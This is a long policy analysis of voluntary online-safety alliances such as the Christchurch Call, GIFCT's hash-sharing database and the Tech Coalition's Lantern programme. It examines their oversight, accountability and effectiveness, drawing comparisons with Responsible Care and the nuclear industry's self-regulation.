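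The companies' commitments are firmer. They promise "immediate, effective measures" against the spread of such content through livestreaming, and regular public reports, with a clear methodology, on how much they detect and remove. The reporting commitment comes closest to a specific duty, since anyone can check whether a company has published a report. But the text gives no interval, format or recipient for the reports, so a company that reports every third year in its own categories could claim to have complied.

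Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube were the first companies to sign up, according to the French Embassy's *The Christchurch Call to Action to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist* content. The United States, home to most of them, stayed out until 2021. Anthropic, OpenAI, Discord and Vimeo joined in November 2023. Meta and Google sent nobody to the leaders' meeting in Paris that month, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president and co-chair, told the BBC that "they don't want to play anymore", according to Witton (2023), in *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows*. That criticism seems to have been the only consequence. The harder problem was services that moderate little or nothing, which have the least reason to join. In September 2022 the leaders were still looking for "options" for dealing with them, according to a New Zealand cabinet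 paper, DPMC's *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023). (DPMC is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.)

### Who could check the Call

New Zealand and France ran the first review of the Christchurch Call's commitments themselves. About a year and a half after the launch, they held a consultation on how supporters had carried out the commitments, which relied on contributions from the Call's own community. The nearest thing to an outside check was the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, a group of more than 50 civil society organisations and individuals. The two governments created it after complaints about how they had written the pledge. *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder Community* (Badiei, 2024) recounts that civil society groups saw the text only after governments and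 companies had settled it, and could not change it. The network's members were volunteers, and New Zealand and France supported a part-time administrator.

In May 2022 the Christchurch Call Advisory Network began to evaluate ten of the Call's supporters: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, India, New Zealand, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. It sent them surveys, searched for other evidence and drafted reports. Officials and executives more senior than those who had answered the surveys objected to the drafts, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023). The project, a Georgia Institute of Technology group that belonged to the network, wrote that members had been told some countries would refuse to deal with the network again if the reports came out. A majority voted to withhold them. The project left on 9 November 2023, complaining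 that the process offered "only the appearance of accountability".

The dispute became a public controversy in New Zealand in April 2024, when Crump (2024) published the government's answers to an official information request in *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports*. DPMC confirmed that the Call's secretariat had worried that publication would undermine trust among supporters, but refused to release the objections, saying this could harm New Zealand's international relations. However, it described the vote as a decision to publish a fuller summary of the findings. The two accounts are compatible, since the network published a 20-page *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023) while the individual reports stayed private.

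Even in the published version, the network reported that it had found it much harder to identify action by supporters "beyond declarations of intent". Supporters also rarely described their work as a response to the Call, so its effect was difficult to measure. Milton Mueller, the project's founder, said that India seemed to have hardly any official commitment to the Call, according to Newstalk ZB's *'We weren't encouraged to criticise'* (2024). A spokesperson for the Call replied that leaders had since endorsed work on a new evaluation process involving all sides.

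The network's weakness was that it depended on the parties it was checking. Supporters decided whether to answer its surveys, and a government that disliked its grade could threaten to stop talking to the network. An evaluator with a legal right to information and a duty to publish would not have had to choose between publishing a grade and keeping a government's cooperation. New Zealand's officials described a similar limit in a July 2023 cabinet paper. They credited social media companies with substantial efforts to improve their recommendation algorithms, but warned that the effects were difficult to understand without independent study. They looked partly to a law, the EU's Digital Services Act, for the audits and data access that such study would need.

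### After New Zealand's money ended

New Zealand stopped funding the Call on 30 June 2024, and the new Christchurch Call Foundation, a charity in Wellington, took over the secretariat the next day, according to Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*. Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister who started the Call, became its unpaid patron. Wolbers (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, welcomed the move and suggested that a government can gain influence over how platforms moderate content by giving up its role. Badiei was more worried about who would govern the foundation, and wanted its rules to give the advisory network a defined role and the wider community a say in choosing the board.

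The foundation found other money. It took in NZ$3.72 million and spent NZ$2.25 million in the year to March 2025, according to New Zealand's Charities Register. The Hewlett Foundation's *Christchurch Call Foundation* records a two-year grant of US$1 million from September 2024. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists one grant for the launch and another, in March 2026, for two more years of work. Canada's government is contributing C$1.37 million between October 2025 and March 2028, according to Public Safety Canada's *Supporting the Christchurch Call community to eliminate TVEC online*. The foundation also relies on companies such as Meta and Microsoft, according to CADE's *New Zealand transforms Christchurch Call into tech-supported NGO*. Canada, Meta and Microsoft were among the ten supporters the network had evaluated, so the foundation would risk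 part of its income by criticising them sharply.

Its projects are mostly research and practical help. With funding from Canada, it is testing ways to reduce the risk of terrorist content in new technology sectors. It is also working on tools for smaller platforms with Robust Open Online Safety Tools, which develops free safety software. In November 2026 it published a report with the VOX-Pol Institute, a research body on online extremism, about how four kinds of violent group use AI. According to the report, general tests of what an AI model can do will miss the ways particular groups use particular tools, so AI developers need evaluations that draw on experts on each group (VOX-Pol, 2026). Developers may well find this advice useful, but they don't have to follow it.

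### What the declarations did achieve

Ardern defended the Call in April 2021 by saying that a framework now existed that had not existed before, according to RNZ's *Ridding internet of all concerning content would be 'unrealistic goal'* (2021). The best evidence that the Call set expectations for companies dates from September 2019, when GIFCT's members announced that they would turn it into an independent organisation. They said the new body would work to fulfil the nine-point plan that companies had released after the Call, according to Scoop's *Tech companies overhaul organisation to stop terrorists online* (2019). The companies also cited the attack and how fast the gunman's video had spread, so they might have reorganised without the Call. But they did measure the new organisation against it, and governments had a shared text to cite when pressing them.

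The claim that declarations bring in states that had no policy is harder to judge. The Call grew from 17 governments to 56, but signing it does not show that a government adopted a policy. The network's evaluation doesn't settle the question, because most of the six governments it examined were wealthy democracies that had been active on the subject for years. WeProtect has better evidence, since a handful of governments used its framework for national strategies, but its reviews do not describe what those countries had beforehand. A declaration probably helps most when a government is willing to act but short of expertise, and in that case the declaration needs no enforcement power.

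Crisis protocols are the Call's most concrete achievement. Its supporters promised to develop ways of responding together when footage of an attack spreads, and they used the resulting protocol after a terrorist attack in New Lynn, a suburb of Auckland. Witton reports that they used it again during an occupation of the grounds of New Zealand's Parliament, when an alternative media outlet tried to share a conspiracy video about the Christchurch killings. Neither use came with a count of the copies that companies stopped, so the cases are evidence that the supporters were prepared, but not that fewer people saw the material. Companies also had good reason to cooperate, since none of the large ones wanted to host footage of another massacre. The protocol solved a coordination problem among willing parties, and voluntary promises can work quite well for that.

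## Shared hash databases

Crisis protocols work quickly only if a company can recognise footage that its own staff have not seen. Companies do this with shared lists of hashes, and they use the same method against CSAM.

### From one organisation's decision to another's

When IWF analysts find an image, a human assessor decides whether it shows child sexual abuse and grades its severity under British sentencing guidelines. A separate team checks these assessments. Software computes the image's hash, which the IWF adds to its list with the grade and other details. According to the IWF, a company that subscribes to the list hashes its users' uploads and can block any that match.

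Classification is often the hard part because it can be difficult to tell a 17-year-old from an adult, and the IWF must be certain that a person is under 18 before it asks for removal. The Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database, which holds intelligence on victims the authorities have already identified, helps with this. One entry about an older teenager can allow an analyst to remove hundreds of web addresses.

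GIFCT's database follows the same steps, except that member companies do most of the classifying. Suppose a video site finds a propaganda film. It computes the film's hash and, if the film meets GIFCT's inclusion criteria, adds the hash to the database. The entry includes labels that describe the content but no information about the user who posted it. Later someone uploads the film to a file-storage service that also uses the database. The service's software finds the match and sends the film to a reviewer, who confirms the match and applies the service's own rules. The reviewer may delete the film or leave it up, because adding a hash triggers no automatic action on another member's platform, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

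### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash, such as SHA-256, identifies one particular file. If a website resaves a picture at a smaller size, the picture looks the same, but its hash is completely different. Exact hashes therefore almost never match the wrong file, but they miss every copy that is not identical.

A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* quotes GIFCT's account of how a company computes one. Software turns the picture black and white, resizes it to a standard format and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of simple patterns of light and dark. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released in 2019, keeps 256 of the resulting numbers and records each as 1 if it is above the median and 0 otherwise, giving a 256-bit string. Similar pictures produce similar strings,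 so software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ. Companies commonly treat 31 or fewer differing bits as a match.

Two unrelated pictures almost never match by chance at that threshold. Their hashes differ in about 128 bits on average, as two runs of 256 coin tosses would. The standard deviation for coin tosses is √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8, so a difference of 31 bits is about 12 standard deviations below the average. False matches come mostly from pictures that look alike or contain very little detail. The table compares four invented uploads with one listed picture at three possible thresholds.

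| Upload | Differing bits | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 31 | Threshold of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listed picture, saved again at a smaller size | 8 | Match | Match | Match |
| A harmless photograph with almost the same composition | 26 | No match | False match | False match |
| A poor-quality copy of the listed picture | 36 | Missed copy | Missed copy | Match |
| An unrelated holiday photograph | 127 | No match | No match | No match |

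No threshold gets all four right. A stricter one spares the harmless photograph and misses the poor copy, while a looser one catches both.

False matches become a bigger problem as a company handles more uploads. Suppose a service receives 10 million pictures a day, 100 of which are copies of listed images, and its software finds all 100. If one innocent picture in a million also matches, reviewers see 10 false matches a day. If a looser threshold raises that rate to one in 100,000, they see 100 false matches, which is half of everything they review. That may be acceptable if a person checks each match, but it is much worse if software closes accounts automatically.

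GIFCT says its database supports both types of hash. Its *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* says that perceptual hashes take more computing power and storage, but that combining the two types balances accuracy, coverage and cost.

An exact match can also wrongly flag a post. A news programme and a recruitment channel may show the same clip of an execution, and a hash cannot distinguish them because it contains no information about why someone posted the clip. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps smaller platforms deal with terrorist material, points out that context often determines whether such content breaks a rule or a law. It also notes that hash databases for terrorist content are small compared with those for CSAM.

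### What the databases hold

In 2025 the IWF's assessors examined 514,831 images and videos of child sexual abuse, of which 317,101 were new to its hash list. The rest were mostly existing entries that assessors checked or described in more detail. About 95% of the hashes are for still images. Only 54 of the IWF's 228 members subscribed to the list. Some of the others presumably do not handle pictures from users, so the share among companies that could use the list is probably higher.

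INHOPE's exchange holds web addresses rather than hashes. Each record gives the location of one suspected image or video. Hotlines exchanged 4.78 million of these records in 2025 and confirmed that the material was illegal in about two-thirds of them. A hotline can use an address to find out whom to contact, but the address loses its value once the file moves, whereas a hash can identify the file wherever it turns up.

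Hotlines seem to pass on addresses much faster than hosts act on them. According to INHOPE, hosting companies received 76% of the addresses within a day, but only 10% of removals happened that quickly. The true times may be shorter, because hotlines enter the times by hand and treat data entry as a low priority.

GIFCT's database contained about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, representing about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. The average of almost six hashes per item suggests that many hashes are for different versions of the same material. The 2022 killing of one man in Udaipur, India, has the most hashes of any attack, at 119,764, compared with 90,772 for the Christchurch attack. The number of hashes is therefore a poor measure of how serious an attack was.

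According to GIFCT, the database also held about 408,000 distinct items a year earlier, after adding 38,000 in 2024. But the total number of hashes rose by about 123,500 in 2025. Either most of the new hashes were for other versions of material already in the database, or companies removed about as many items as they added. A company may remove a hash after reviewing it, or because it no longer keeps the original file.

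### After an attack

GIFCT's members created the Incident Response Framework in response to Christchurch, according to GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*. Members first tell each other about violence that might produce footage. In 2025 they shared news of 113 incidents, and GIFCT activated the framework for about one in eight of them. Since a revision that September, an activation has taken one of three forms:

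- A Perpetrator Content Incident covers attacks that the attacker or an accomplice filmed or streamed. GIFCT's Operating Board, which consists of member companies, must formally approve it. GIFCT then reviews the footage and tells members and relevant governments that it is circulating. Members can add hashes of the footage to the database under a label for that attack.
- A Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers who had a significant online presence but produced no footage as part of the attack. Members share information that may help them find related accounts and activity.
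- An Incident Advisory covers events that are confused or have no clear end. GIFCT can change it to another type once more is known.

GIFCT also sends members a bulletin after an activation, and it holds a debrief with governments and civil society groups when the attacker produced footage.

GIFCT's report for 2024 counts seven activations that year, but its running list, *Incident Response Activity*, shows five. There were 14 in 2025. The list and later GIFCT announcements show at least 24 between January and late October 2026. Attacks did not necessarily become more common, since the revised framework covers a broader range of harms. But activations for attackers' own footage rose from two in 2025 to ten in those months of 2026. The wider scope is less likely to explain that rise because the old framework also covered filmed attacks, though the board may have become more willing to act.

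As GIFCT describes it, an activation obliges members to do almost nothing. They receive alerts and may contribute hashes, but the procedure doesn't require them to search for copies, remove any they find or tell GIFCT how many there were. An activation helps members act faster if they want to, but they can also ignore the alert.

### A capability without a duty

The database also fails the test of a specific duty between attacks. A company must sign an information-sharing agreement and follow a code of conduct to use the database, but it doesn't have to use it. A company can meet GIFCT's membership criterion on technology merely by expressing interest in such tools. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, and it names 23 platforms that had connected to the database or were doing so by then. TikTok, Snap and Roblox, which joined GIFCT that year, are not among the 23. The IWF also lets members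 decide whether to subscribe to its hash list. Britain now requires some services to match hashes, but that duty comes from the regulator's codes.

There is also no outside check on what members do with matches. GIFCT does not dictate how members use hashes or enforce their own rules, so a member could receive matches from the database and ignore them without breaking any published GIFCT requirement.

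The only obvious disadvantage of leaving GIFCT is losing access to its hash database, which only members can use. X left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work, which suggests it didn't think access was valuable enough to stay.

Losing access would hurt a small company without terrorism specialists much more. JustPaste.it, a site for sharing text and pictures, needed about a month to start using the database to find content for removal, according to Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*. Building a comparable collection would have taken far longer. But a company that values the database this highly already wants to find terrorist material, so it is unlikely to need a threat. Withdrawing access does the least harm to companies that don't want to moderate, and those are the ones an alliance would most need to influence.

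### Power over what counts as a match

A shared database gives its contributors power over which material other companies will treat as suspect. When one member adds a hash, every connected member that checks it will flag copies, and a busy reviewer may well accept the attached label. Some labels call for a lot of judgment. Two companies may easily disagree about whether a song glorifies an attack from ten years ago, though they will usually agree that a message threatens one tomorrow. About 92% of the hashes in GIFCT's database have a label describing the type of behaviour. Roughly three-quarters of these are for glorifying terrorist acts, while only 2% are for imminent and credible threats.

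At first, the database's inclusion criteria covered only images and videos from organisations on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL. A neo-Nazi group's recruitment video, for example, would have been excluded. GIFCT added footage by attackers in 2019, and later added attackers' manifestos and web addresses that lead to listed material. It says that widening the criteria helps to address a bias towards Islamist extremism in counterterrorism work. The original limit made agreement easier because companies could rely on a list that governments had already negotiated, but it also meant that the database reflected those governments' priorities.

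The Operating Board decides when an attacker's footage can enter the database under its own label. In early 2025 the board's only members were the three remaining founders, and Discord and Twitch joined for 2026. A few companies therefore make a decision that affects what users can post on many other services.

The IWF has less discretion because the law defines more of what counts as prohibited material. Its grading is compatible with the laws of five countries and with an international standard for material that is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. Its assessors still have to make difficult judgments about age, but they do not have to decide whether a political message is too extreme.

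When several services remove a user's post at once, the user loses something without having agreed to the rules. Like blocking, removal becomes enforcement power only when it changes what someone does. For example, a human rights group might stop posting footage of atrocities that it had collected as evidence, to avoid losing its account.

### The "content cartel" criticism

The legal scholar evelyn douek made the best-known case against this concentration of power in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She argued that when platforms pool decisions, a post that one wrongly removes can disappear from the others too, the standards of the largest companies can become everyone's, and the public cannot tell who is responsible. She accepted that some problems, most clearly CSAM, need cooperation, and argued that companies should make it transparent and accountable rather than abandon it.

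Civil society organisations sent related objections to GIFCT's founding companies in February 2020, citing the database's growing use and scope, persistent secrecy and the risk that governments on GIFCT's advisory committee would encourage censorship outside the law. They repeated these concerns in a July letter to GIFCT's director, which the digital rights group CDT (2020) published.

Secrecy is partly built into the technology. Nobody can turn a hash back into a picture, which protects victims and prevents the list from spreading the material. But an outsider who obtained the whole database could not see what material it covered. GIFCT does not keep the original files. Members may remove a hash when they no longer have the file, but they do not have to. Once every company has deleted its copy, nobody can look at the original to check whether a remaining hash belonged in the database.

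The available figures don't show how common errors are. Members can record whether they agree with a hash's label and inclusion, but by the end of 2025 they had commented on only about 2% of hashes, or roughly 48,000. They agreed in the vast majority of those cases. Because members chose which hashes to comment on, the agreement rate is weak evidence about the other 98%.

Appeals have a similar gap. GIFCT requires members to let users appeal, but each user appeals to the company that acted. If a journalist persuades one platform that it removed a news clip by mistake, the clip's hash stays in the database unless the member that added it removes it. That member might do so after seeing feedback from the platform that reversed its decision. Until then, another service can flag the same clip. GIFCT's listed reasons for removing a hash do not include a request from the person whose post matched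 it.

The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarises a discussion that raised many of these problems. Participants thought wrongful enforcement was more likely to affect groups that already face discrimination or surveillance, such as Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages. They also warned that small platforms have fewer people to review matches. But one participant thought the human rights risks of not using these tools were probably larger, especially for children. That seems right for CSAM, where matching puts little lawful speech at risk, but much less certain for the glorification of terrorism.

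### GIFCT's reply

GIFCT's main answer is that the database shares information and leaves decisions to each member. This is a good answer to the charge that a few companies directly control what everyone removes, since a member can reject any match. It is less convincing where a platform relies on the label or has too few staff to examine matches. GIFCT doesn't publish how often members reject matches, which would show whether they make their own decisions in practice.

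GIFCT commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess its own effects on human rights while it was reconsidering the scope of its hash database (GIFCT, 2021). It later announced that its staff had taken over management of the database, which had begun under a consortium of companies (GIFCT, 2022). GIFCT now publishes yearly figures on the database and says that its criteria cover high-severity material on which members broadly agree.

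The advisory committee had 20 volunteer members in early 2025: ten from civil society, eight from governments and two from international organisations. GIFCT and its board could reject the committee's advice if they gave reasons, according to GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025). This requirement makes it harder to ignore advice quietly, but the companies on the board still make the final decision. GIFCT announced a new advisory council in November 2026.

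The most relevant outside review came from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START). In 2024 its researchers led a working group on the database with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. They reported on how members used the database, how effective it was and whether its criteria worked. The recommendations concerned transparency and accuracy, and GIFCT (2025) promised to implement them during 2025.

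START's review provided more outside scrutiny than the database had under the founding companies alone. But GIFCT convened the working group and member companies took part in it, so the review fell short of an audit by a body with its own right to information. Progress also looks slow on at least one point. After the working group's findings, GIFCT said it would address the barriers that stop members from giving feedback on hashes, but the share of hashes with feedback was about 2% at the end of 2024 and about 2% a year later.

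### Whether sharing reduces circulation

Hash matching clearly finds copies, and a large share of the files that companies report to NCMEC are duplicates. It is much harder to show that sharing hashes between companies reduces how much material circulates, because a large platform might have caught most of the same files with its own hashes and software.

In *Combating Terrorist-Related Content Through AI and Information Sharing*, Heller (2019) asked whether GIFCT's database was effective. Guidance from GIFCT (2023) suggested that companies could track how many items they removed because of shared hashes and how many they found by other means. GIFCT's report for 2025 still gives the number of hashes in the database but not the number of removals they led to. By contrast, the Tech Coalition reports that signals shared through Lantern had supported more than 350,000 enforcement actions by the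 end of 2025.

Even a count of removals would need to be compared with what companies would have removed without sharing. Suppose a company removes 10,000 videos after matches with the shared database. If its own systems would have caught 9,000 of them just as quickly, sharing accounts for only 1,000. The best evidence would probably come from companies that connect to the database at different times. Researchers could measure how long known videos stay available on each service before and after it connects, and compare the change with the change over the same period on services that haven't connected yet. Small platforms would probably show the largest effect, since they have the fewest hashes of their own.

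In August 2026 GIFCT and the Home Office published a report on how terrorists and violent extremists use file-sharing platforms. According to GIFCT, their material remained available there despite hash matching, platform rules and reports from users and police. The report shows the limits of hash matching but doesn't measure its effect, and the companies might have hosted much more of this material without these measures. Links posted elsewhere were a particular difficulty, because a company may not recognise what a web address leads to.

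The database also covers only the companies that connect to it. GIFCT's advisory committee observed that there was not much evidence of terrorist content on the platforms that joined in 2024, and that many higher-risk platforms may not want to join. Members could therefore remove every copy of a video from their own services while it remained easy to find on a site that did not use the database.

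## Conditions of membership and the threat of exclusion

An alliance can decide which companies to admit and keep, but it cannot force a high-risk platform to connect to a shared database. Refusing or removing a member is the only sanction it can impose without help from a government, a court or advertisers. Economists analyse such arrangements as clubs, groups that provide something to their members and can withhold it from everyone else. A swimming club, for example, can enforce its rules because anyone it expels loses access to the pool. The threat of exclusion works only if membership is worth something and somebody notices when a member breaks the rules.

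Industry alliances often struggle with the first condition because outsiders share much of what an alliance achieves. If an alliance improves the industry's reputation or persuades ministers to drop a bill, every company benefits, including one that the alliance has just expelled. Jennifer Nash notes that firms can enjoy many of a trade association's collective benefits, such as the results of lobbying, without joining. An expelled company loses only the benefits reserved for members, such as access to a tool.

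Suppose again that a company would save £2 million a year by dropping its reviews of flagged files, and that membership brings it private benefits worth £3 million a year. If the alliance detects half of all breaches, the expected loss from expulsion is £1.5 million and the company drops the reviews. If it detects 80%, the expected loss is £2.4 million and the company keeps them. But if membership is worth only £1 million, the company drops the reviews even if it is certain to be caught. It can also resign before it is expelled, so expulsion costs it little more than leaving would.

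A club that doesn't check its members may also attract firms with poor records that want to hide behind its good name. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes this problem, which economists call adverse selection. It also describes moral hazard, in which a firm may make less effort after joining because it feels less pressure from campaigners and regulators.

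### Responsible Care

King and Lenox tested these predictions on the American chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Much of the damage came from the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Polls suggested that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body of about 180 firms, responded in October 1989 with a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

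The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but specified no amount, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had a policy of expelling firms that persistently ignored the programme, but had expelled none by the time of the study.

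American law requires factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could compare members with outsiders. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and line of business.

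Firms that polluted more than comparable firms were more likely to belong to the programme, as adverse selection would predict. Large firms and firms with well-known names also joined more often, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their lines of business. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members made progress, but no faster than before the programme began.

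The result on improvement is weaker than it looks. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did.

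Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the selection problem more directly. They followed 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and looked for reasons a firm might join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a firm's New Jersey plant might persuade the firm to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. If the pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana, any change there is more likely to come from membership. The method fails if firms copy cleaner technology from one plant to another.

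Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of that decline. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average reduction from membership. It found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

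Both studies compare members of a club that hardly enforced its rules with firms outside it. They are good evidence that a code without checks or penalties does little, but they cannot show that expelling firms would have helped. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the association began requiring independent certification of every participant in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

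### The nuclear institute and its regulator

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute assesses how safely its members run their plants. Joseph Rees, a scholar who studied it in detail, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, according to King and Lenox.

The institute's strongest sanction was to give its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator. It had done this twice. Each time the commission carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. For a power company, losing a plant's output is far worse than losing a place in a trade body. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which the institute could turn to when persuasion failed.

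It also helped that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent money on safety lost less business to rivals. The evidence of success is harder to test than the evidence on Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that nearly all firms in concentrated industries tend to join such programmes at about the same time, which leaves few outsiders to compare them with. Rees's judgment may be right, but tighter government regulation after Three Mile Island could explain some of the improvement.

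### What a company agrees to when it joins Lantern

Lantern, the Tech Coalition's exchange for signals about child sexual exploitation, has the most detailed conditions of any company-run alliance in the field. An applicant must show that it has a dedicated team able to review signals and investigate them by hand, and privacy policies that tell users how it shares their information. It then signs a legal agreement with the other participants. By the end of 2025, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions had enrolled, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

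The agreement and the programme's rules limit which signals a company can share. The law and the company's published terms or privacy policy must permit the sharing. The signal must relate to a breach of the company's rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it must be necessary and proportionate. An employee has to check the material before uploading it and add at least one label from Lantern's official list. Companies also have to delete old signals on a set schedule. In 2025 they removed 44,210 signals, some because they were old and others because they did not meet the rules.

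A company that receives a signal must review it independently and can act only if it finds a breach of its own policies. In one case, Meta investigated a man after a police request and found signs that he was selling abuse material. It reported him to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases, then closed and reported them. Microsoft took action against several Xbox accounts. The police later made multiple arrests. Without Meta's information, Block would have struggled to connect the payments to abuse, because such payments look ordinary to a payment company.

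The rule on independent review matters because a mistaken signal could lead several services to close someone's accounts. It is hard to enforce because a breach would happen inside the receiving company's systems. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, which the coalition commissioned before the program's launch in 2023, recorded a commitment from participants to review signals by hand. But BSR warned that some participants might act on signals automatically, without verifying them on their own platforms.

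BSR was also concerned about scope creep. At the time of its assessment, participants could not enter information about children or teenage users into the database. In 2025 the Tech Coalition introduced a procedure for signals about minors who are the main perpetrators. Companies must take extra care to verify such signals, label them as sensitive and work with the coalition to send them only to the company directly concerned. There are good reasons for the change, since one of the coalition's cases involved a 17-year-old who appeared to have coerced two girls, but it shows that Lantern's scope can expand.

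Lantern also differs from the nuclear institute in how it deals with governments. Its participants promise to refuse contributions from officials, challenge officials' attempts to access the database and disclose any such attempt within 14 days. Companies still report individual offenders to NCMEC and the police. But the coalition doesn't tell any regulator which companies are doing badly, so it has only its own sanctions to use.

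### Who meets the conditions

Every participant has to complete training and a compliance review each year. In 2025, 30 of the 31 companies did so, and the other had joined in late December and was not yet due. The lack of failures could mean that the companies take the rules seriously, that the review is easy to pass, or both. The coalition could make the review more convincing by publishing what it covers and how many problems it finds.

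The coalition has been much more lenient about whether companies contribute. Participants are supposed to regularly share signals, give feedback on other companies' signals or report what they did with them. Only 12 companies met this standard in 2024 and 23 in 2025. The other eight, including Adobe, Cloudflare, OnlyFans and Zoom, stayed enrolled. The coalition says companies need more time to prepare for this requirement than for the rules on compliance, signal quality and human rights. That is reasonable for a company that has just joined, and four companies had not yet finished setting up their access. But a participant can evidently miss the standard for a year and stay enrolled.

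Lantern therefore nearly passes the three tests for how companies handle signals. Many of its rules are specific, the coalition checks compliance, and a company that broke them could lose access. The checks are not fully independent, because the coalition's board consists of senior staff from member companies. Lantern has much less power over whether a company does anything useful with the signals.

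### Actions per hundred signals

The Tech Coalition publishes how many signals companies share and how many actions they take as a result. The 2023–24 figures in the table are the totals since launch minus the 2025 figures.

| | 2023–24 | 2025 | Since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | 1,064,380 | 983,602 | 2,047,982 |
| Actions against accounts | 133,071 | 31,504 | 164,575 |
| Actions against web addresses | 135,466 | 27,646 | 163,112 |
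| Actions against pieces of content | 8,341 | 17,778 | 26,119 |
| All actions | 276,878 | 76,928 | 353,806 |
| Actions per 100 signals | 26.0 | 7.8 | 17.3 |

On these figures, companies took about 8 actions per 100 signals in 2025, compared with about 17 since launch and 26 before 2025. The total number of signals excludes those that companies have since deleted, but even if all 44,210 signals deleted in 2025 dated from earlier years, the rate before 2025 would still be about 25.

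The fall doesn't necessarily mean that Lantern became less useful, because companies choose whether to report outcomes. Only 26 did so for 2025, at different stages of setting up their systems, and the coalition calls the figures a minimum. More companies reported than in 2024, so a lack of reports doesn't obviously explain the fall. But a change in how one large company counts could outweigh new reports from a dozen small ones.

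Some kinds of signal are also more useful than others. About 96% of the signals in 2025 were web addresses or hashes, which companies can upload in bulk and which may match nothing on another service. Only 6,941 were account details, and the coalition says there were fewer of these than the year before. An account can lead investigators to a whole network, as in the Cash App case. The coalition also wants companies to share more recent signals, since others may already have dealt with older activity. A signal that matches an account a company has already closed may confirm the company's decision but produces no new action.

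The ratio is not a success rate, because one signal can lead to 18 closed accounts, several companies can act on the same signal, and a signal from 2024 can lead to an action in 2025. The totals also don't show how many of these accounts the companies would have found on their own a month later. The coalition plans to collect outcomes throughout the year instead of relying on an annual survey. This should improve the figures, but it will also make 2026 harder to compare with earlier years.

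### Getting into GIFCT

GIFCT has six conditions for membership. Most of them concern what a company publishes, so a company can meet them without moderating well.

| What GIFCT requires | What it accepts as evidence | Could an outsider identify a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on terrorist and violent extremist activity | An explicit statement in a public policy | Yes, by reading the policy |
| The ability to act on users' reports and appeals | An explanation of how users can report and appeal | Only partly, since the handling is private |
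| A desire to explore technical solutions | Automated tools, or an expression of interest in them | Hardly |
| Regular transparency reports | Published reports with numbers of removals | Mostly, though "regular" could mean many things |
| Respect for human rights | A public commitment that cites the UN's guiding principles for business | Yes for the text, but not for conduct |
| Support for civil society groups that challenge extremism | An account of how the company seeks to work with them | Hardly |

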